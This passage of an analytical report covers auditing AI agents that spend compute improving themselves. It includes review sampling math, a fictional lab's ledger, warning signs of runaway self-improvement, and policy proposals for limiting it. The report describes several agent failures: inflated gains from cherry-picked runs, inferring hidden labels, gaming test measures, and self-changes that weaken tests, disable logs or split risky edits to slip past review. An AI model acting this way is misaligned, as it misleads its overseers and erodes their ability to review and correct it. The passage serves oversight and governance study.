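(The text of the paper gives slightly smaller differences than this table, 13.0 and 18.4 points.) When the agents measured their own scores, two more days of compute brought no progress. Errors in these scores can misdirect the search as well as make the report misleading, because the agents use the same scores to choose what to try next. In one type of failure, a bug produced a perfect score, and the agents could no longer recognize a real improvement.

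Earlier researchers had attributed such stagnation to overfitting, in which agents adapt their solutions to the data that guides the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found little sign of this. Picking the final solution with the search data worked almost as well as picking it with data the search had never used. They conclude that the agents stagnated because noisy, inconsistent scoring let bad solutions survive by luck. Scoring every candidate the same way, outside the agent's control, may therefore matter more than saving a fresh dataset for the final choice. The researchers expect that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute.

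Agents can also infer hidden labels from repeated scoring, as Wen and colleagues' agents did. The lab can make this harder by limiting the number of submissions. For the equal-compute comparison, the lab should use problems the agent has never been scored on.

### Reviewing projects at random

People can't read the full record of every project, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If a share p of projects have serious faults, the chance that n reviews find at least one of them is

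1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 10%, 22 reviews give a 90% chance. Rarer faults take more reviews.

| Share of projects with faults | Reviews for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

These figures assume many projects and a reviewer who never misses a fault. If reviewers catch only half the faults, finding one of the 10% of projects that are faulty takes 45 reviews. A small lab needs fewer reviews because each one covers more of the total. With 40 projects, four of them faulty, 17 reviews are enough if the reviewer catches every fault.

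Projects should be selected for review at random, because an agent that could predict which ones people will check could take more care with those. A lab can also draw GPU-hours at random and review the projects that used them, which makes large projects more likely to be selected. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample a company's accounts by the dollar instead of by the invoice. If faulty projects account for 10% of the improvement compute, 22 such draws have a 90% chance of selecting at least one.

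Reviewers need the code and logs as well as the write-up. When Zhang and colleagues gave reviewing agents access to the code and logs, the average scores of all three writing agents fell. They made the access read-only so that reviewers couldn't alter the evidence. Two of the human researchers also inspected every paper and its files together. A lab could have agents screen every project and keep the random sample for human reviewers, who would also find out what the screening misses.

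### One quarter's accounts

A fictional lab gives its agents 100,000 GPU-hours for a quarter, with tokens converted to GPU-hours. The lab recorded 70,000 hours under production, 18,000 under improvement and 12,000 under evaluation. Of the evaluation hours, 5,000 went to scoring production results, 4,000 to testing improvement projects and 3,000 to the audit. Improvement therefore used 22,000 hours, or 25,000 with the audit.

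For the four improvement projects, the claimed gains come from the agents' reports and the audited gains come from comparisons on fresh problems. One unit of output is what the old methods produce in an hour.

| Project | Cost in hours | Claimed gain | Audited gain | Production hours that used it | Extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list of errors | 1,500 | 7% | 6% | 60,000 | 3,600 |
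| New search procedure | 7,500 | 20% | 12% | 40,000 | 4,800 |
| Agent's rewrite of its own code | 12,000 | 15% | 0% | 30,000 | 0 |
| New planner, stopped after a pilot | 1,000 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22,000 | | | | 8,400 |

The agents reported that the changes added 16,700 units of output, but the audit found about half that. If the lab had used all 25,000 hours for production, it would have made 16,600 more units that quarter. However, two of the changes will stay in use, so the lab also has to count what they will add later.

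Dividing the compute spent on a project by its audited gain gives the hours of production needed to save that much compute. The error list needed 25,000 hours and has already been used for 60,000. The search procedure needs 62,500 and has been used for 40,000, so at the same rate of production it will break even about a month into the next quarter. Its audited gain is only an estimate, but even if the true gain is 8%, it will break even before that quarter ends.

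The lab's decision to fund the planner was reasonable, even though the planner produced nothing. As in the pilot example, the project stopped when it failed to meet its condition, so it used only 1,000 hours.

The rewrite used more than half of the improvement compute. The agent had based its figure of a 15% gain on the best of several runs, and new runs showed no gain. The 12,000 hours used on the rewrite would have yielded 12,000 units of output in production, so the self-investment was wasteful. If the agent asks for another 15,000 hours to extend the rewrite, the lab should refuse unless there is new evidence.

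Suppose the two successful changes serve all 70,000 production hours in the next quarter. Together they raise output by about 18.7%, or 13,100 units, bringing the total to 21,500. The lab then recovers its 25,000 hours between three and four weeks into the third quarter. Without the rewrite, it would have recovered the hours spent on the other projects less than five weeks into the second. The improvement work will therefore be worth the compute it used if both changes remain useful for that long, but only because the two successful projects make up for the rewrite, which was the largest. Next quarter, the lab should fund more work like the first two projects and require a pilot before any large rewrite.

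At the start, the agents had also forecast the chances of an audited gain of at least 5%, giving 90% for the error list, 60% for the search procedure, 80% for the rewrite and 30% for the planner. Their average Brier score is 0.225, hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The rewrite forecast accounts for 71% of the total. Four forecasts are too few to judge the agents, but over several quarters the lab could find out whether they are especially overconfident about changes to themselves.

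### Objections to auditing

#### The audit uses compute too

In the example, the audit took 3% of the budget. That is reasonable when the result affects a decision about another 15,000 hours, but the same audit would be far too large for a 500-hour project.

Labs often can't afford to repeat comparisons at the scale of frontier training. OpenRSI, a project building tests for agents that develop large models, lists sample tasks in which a single run takes between 5,815 and 20,864 hours of Nvidia H100 time. Even at the low end, running two methods 17 times each would take almost 200,000 hours. A lab has to compare the methods at a smaller scale, and the gains may not carry over to full scale, or run them once or twice at full scale and treat the result as weak evidence.

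Expert time may be scarcer than compute. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because grading each one took a specialist days. Most labs will therefore have to review a sample rather than everything.

#### The categories blur

Some experiments, such as those on training recipes, can serve as both production and improvement. No labeling rule can fully separate the two, but the lab can check whether the label changes the conclusion. Suppose that 5,000 of the production hours in the example also helped to develop the search procedure. Counting all of them toward that project raises its total to 12,500 hours and its break-even point to about 104,000 hours of production. By the end of the next quarter, the procedure will have served 110,000 hours, so the project will still have saved more compute than it used. If the two ways of counting had led to different conclusions, the lab should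 have reported both figures.

#### Long-term bets look wasteful early

At the end of the quarter, the search procedure had not yet saved as much compute as it had used, though it was on course to. Larger changes can take much longer, and early scores can be misleading, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments. The lab should therefore judge each project on the date its sponsor wrote down at the beginning, so that a team can't describe a failed project as a long-term bet.

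An early project may also reduce the compute that later ones need, as the meta agents in the hyperagent experiments did. If each project's entry in the ledger lists the earlier work it builds on, the lab can credit part of the saving to that work. The lab could also set aside a fixed share of the improvement compute for ideas whose benefits nobody can date, and check only that the agents did the work they describe. It wouldn't be able to tell for years whether that share was well used.

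#### Measures become targets

Agents and the people who run them will adapt to the audit. They can get good forecast scores by proposing only safe projects, or understate the compute spent on improvement by describing it as production. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only if nothing else depends on them. If a high forecast also brings a project more compute, its sponsor has a reason to exaggerate.

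Independent evaluators also have trouble with this. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, but the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated suspect attempts. According to R&D World, discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR doesn't consider any of its figures robust.

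A lab can limit the problem by replacing its test problems every quarter and keeping one measure that never affects how much compute the agents get. If the agents keep improving on the other measures but not on that one, they have probably learned to pass the tests.

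## How to notice runaway self-investment, and who should set its limits

An audit can find wasteful self-investment, which produces less than the same compute would have in production runs. Self-investment is runaway when it keeps growing by the agents' own decisions, faster than people can review it, whether or not it is wasteful. The fictional lab's rewrite was wasteful but not runaway, because people could still refuse to extend it. Self-investment would be runaway at a lab where agents improved their own code hundreds of times a week and nobody knew what most of the changes did, even if each change brought a real gain.

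The gains don't make that safe. A change that speeds up an agent can also weaken a test, switch off a log or give the agent access it doesn't need, and none of this appears in a productivity figure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* that faster AI research could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. Anthropic says the rare misbehavior of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

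People still set the research priorities at AI companies, but they closely supervise less of the work. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. That figure measures delegation, and a company can delegate a lot of work and still keep track of it.

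### When review falls behind

Suppose a lab's reviewers can check 40 changes a week. Its agents propose 20 changes to their own code in the first week, and that number grows by 30% a week.

| Weeks since the start | New changes that week | Changes awaiting review | Weeks needed to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 44 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 57 | 21 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 97 | 112 | 2.8 |
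| 8 | 163 | 320 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 276 | 728 | 18.2 |

Review falls behind in week 3, and by week 8 people have checked only half of the 640 changes. If changes have to wait for review, research slows to the reviewers' pace, and managers will be tempted to approve changes unread. If agents adopt changes before review, then by week 8 they have altered the code about 300 times since the oldest unreviewed change.

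Hiring more reviewers doesn't help for long. With twice as many, the lab falls behind in week 6 instead of week 3, and with ten times as many, it falls behind in week 12.

Automated review has a similar limit. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck there and that an AI reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. If such a tool could safely clear two thirds of the changes by itself, the people in the example would fall behind in week 7. A reviewer built on the same model as the agents may also miss the same errors they do.

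The lab could instead review a random sample, which works well for estimating how common faults are. But 40 reviews cover only a quarter of the changes in week 8, so a single dangerous change would go unreviewed three times out of four.

Growth of 30% a week probably wouldn't last, because the agents would run short of compute or ideas. At 5% a week, the same reviewers would fall behind in week 15, which leaves time to react if someone is watching the count.

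### Signs of a runaway loop

No lab seems to have published a test for runaway self-investment. The signs suggested here come from its definition and from failures researchers have seen in smaller systems, and each sign also has an innocent explanation.

A rising share of compute spent on improvement is the easiest warning sign to measure, provided the lab keeps a compute ledger. If the share starts at 22% and grows by a quarter of its value every three months, it passes half within a year. The lab may have intended this, because a plan to invest first and produce later begins with a very high share. A new model can also justify an increase by making it worthwhile to rebuild old tools. To tell whether the growth is runaway, the lab should check who approved each increase and when the original plan expected the share to fall. If the agents approved the increases themselves and the plan gave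 no date for a fall, the lab should be concerned.

Sometimes the date for switching to production keeps moving. Postponing can be justified if the sponsor extends the project or improvement is going better than expected, but a moving end date can make every postponement look correct. The lab can check by comparing the agent's measured progress with its forecast. If growth is far below the forecast, the improvements will take longer than planned to make up for the compute they used, and the agent may already have missed the point where it should have switched.

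Some improvements are useful only for making further improvements. An agent might, for example, speed up the tool that tests changes to the program that rewrites its planner. Such work can still help indirectly, as it did in the hyperagent experiments. To check, the lab can freeze the old and new improvers and give both the same compute on a fresh production problem. If the new one does no better, the lab has no evidence that the chain of improvements has been useful for anything beyond further improvement.

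A growing review backlog might only mean that agents have started splitting their work into smaller pieces, or that reviewers are on vacation. Measuring the backlog in hours of review instead of number of changes would settle this. If each change takes a quarter as long to check, 160 changes are no more work than 40 used to be. Reviewers should still read some related changes together, because an agent could split a risky change into parts that each look harmless.

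Flat results on outside tasks suggest that the loop is improving only its own scores, as seemed to happen when Ren and colleagues reran the two Gödel machines. But a test can also be too easy or too noisy to show a gain. Running a much stronger agent on the same test helps check for this. If it scores no higher, the test is probably the problem.

A productive runaway loop won't show this last sign, so good results on outside tasks are no reason to ignore a backlog. Those results may make the problem harder to deal with, because slowing the loop would mean giving up real output.

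### Letting agents decide within a budget

In the most permissive arrangement, people fix the total compute and let the agents divide it. Agents see results as they come in, and having a person approve every change would slow them down a lot. The Darwin Gödel Machine already works roughly this way, with people setting the number of rounds.

One objection is that agents don't yet judge such things well. Those that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on ideas too early.

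A compute budget also doesn't limit the number of changes. Suppose the agents in the review example have 2,000 GPU-hours a week for self-investment and each change takes 100, so they can make 20 changes a week. If they get 30% more efficient every week, the same 2,000 hours are enough for 163 changes by week 8, and the backlog is exactly as large as before. People who leave the split to agents therefore also need to limit how many unreviewed changes can be in use at once.

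### Ceilings and thresholds that companies set

A company could set such limits itself, for example by letting agents use up to a quarter of their compute for self-investment and requiring a person's approval for anything beyond that. The published policies instead set thresholds that lead to more safeguards and scrutiny.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has a threshold for automated research and development. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires all of the following:

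- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- Automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive isn't enough by itself to double the rate.

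The July revision also clarified that the threshold isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI, because the trend might continue. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it has found difficult to define.

Anthropic may be close to the threshold. In August it said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, and METR estimated in November that the rate of progress had about doubled. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, says this crosses the threshold, but the other conditions also have to hold, and Anthropic makes that determination itself.

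Even then, the policy doesn't cap self-investment. The company's plans include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems, which could help a lab notice a runaway loop. The threshold alone might not, because it measures how fast models improve, not how much of the work anyone has reviewed.

Companies can also rewrite their own limits. In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead." Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it clearly leads its competitors with a model past the threshold but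 can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow.

### Limits from outside

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for future coordination, not to slow down now.

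Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing development altogether.

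A wait slows a faster loop more. Suppose each model builds its successor and generations don't overlap. If building a successor takes 90 days, a 60-day wait cuts the number of generations a year from about four to 2.4. If it takes 30 days, the same wait cuts the number from twelve to four. The wait also gives reviewers time to catch up. In the review example, 60 days is just enough to clear the backlog from week 8 if the agents propose nothing new in the meantime. The backlog from week 10 would take more than 120 days.

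In practice, older models would keep working during the wait, so the delay would be smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. This assumes the wait applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which by the same forecasting model would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

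Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the split directly. AI companies would disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the companies would then use no more than a set share for research that makes models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities) by a year. This is the closest published proposal to a ceiling on the improvement share, but its cap would also cover capabilities research that people direct themselves.

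*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates caps as equal to or slightly better than waiting periods, roughly speaking, and favors combining them if politics allows. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has longer-term benefits. Both depend on knowing where the compute goes. As Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company could evade almost any such limit by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors.

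The public bodies and nonprofits working on standards have been more cautious. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to work out good practice with developers, not impose requirements on them, and that this work could later inform formal standards. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, is also writing guidance with developers. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no agreement on its form.

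### Arguments against limits

#### Rivals may not wait

A lab that holds its agents to 40 changes a week gives up three quarters of the changes it could have made in week 8. A competitor without such a limit may get ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow, but that slowing down alone would put a lab at too great a disadvantage.

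Anthropic says a pause by one company would mostly change who leads. A meaningful pause would need several leading labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification is hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That advantage would shrink if export controls on chips failed. It also wouldn't keep an American company that slowed down from losing ground to another American company. Preventing that would require a rule that applies to both.

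The value of winning the race is also hard to estimate. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyzes the choice to start recursive self-improvement as a two-party game and argues that there aren't even clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes.

#### Limits may favor incumbents

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a bill that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier system. That threshold is about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks therefore expects the rules to burden smaller developers and help well-funded ones. His concern is reasonable because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. For example, the fictional lab's audit would use 30% of a budget a tenth the size of that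 lab's.

A higher cutoff would answer much of this. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks says some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. But Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it applies only after harm occurs and someone can trace the cause. Tracing it could be difficult if nobody reviewed the change responsible.

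#### Slower improvement also slows safety research

Better agents can do safety research too. Anthropic's $18,000 project, for example, was about supervising stronger models. Holding back a new model or search procedure could therefore delay work that would make later models safer.

Both main proposals try to avoid this. Amodei's wait applies only to using a new model to increase the capabilities of later ones, and Larsen and Dean's cap leaves out safety research, which could receive some of the compute that the cap frees. But many improvements help both safety and capability research. A search procedure developed for safety experiments will often work for capability experiments too, and a company under a cap has an incentive to label work as safety research. An auditor would need to see what each project did and which later projects used its results.

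### What outside reviewers need to see

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report shows what can go wrong when reviewers depend on a company's own account. METR examined the report's section on automated research, along with some unpublished material. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate.

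METR found weaknesses in the staff survey and also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, a mistake like that moves the result by five percentage points. METR could have missed it if it had seen only the summary. For self-investment, the equivalent of the individual survey answers is the original record of every change, showing who or what proposed it, when it went into use and whether a person reviewed it.

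METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, and recommended that the company report measures that would give earlier warning. Reviewers need similar measures to catch a runaway loop, because the answer to whether agents can do research without people might remain "no" for months while the backlog grows. They would learn more from weekly counts of proposed and reviewed changes, the share of compute spent on improving methods, and every revision to the date for switching to production.

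METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A lack of public reports would be of little use for detecting self-investment, which can happen entirely inside a company. Outside reviewers therefore need to be able to run their own tests, such as equal-compute comparisons on fresh problems.

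They also need information quickly. Under its July policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and when there is a full external review, it asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. In the example with 30% weekly growth, the number of changes triples in 30 days and grows thirtyfold in three months. Reviewers working inside the company could follow the counts as they change, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have such access.

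Under the policy, outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can withhold information from them only for legal reasons. These are strong protections, but a full review is mandatory only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Unless the trust that helps oversee Anthropic requests a review earlier, a self-improvement loop could become too fast for the company's own reviewers to keep up with, long before anyone outside has a right to examine it.
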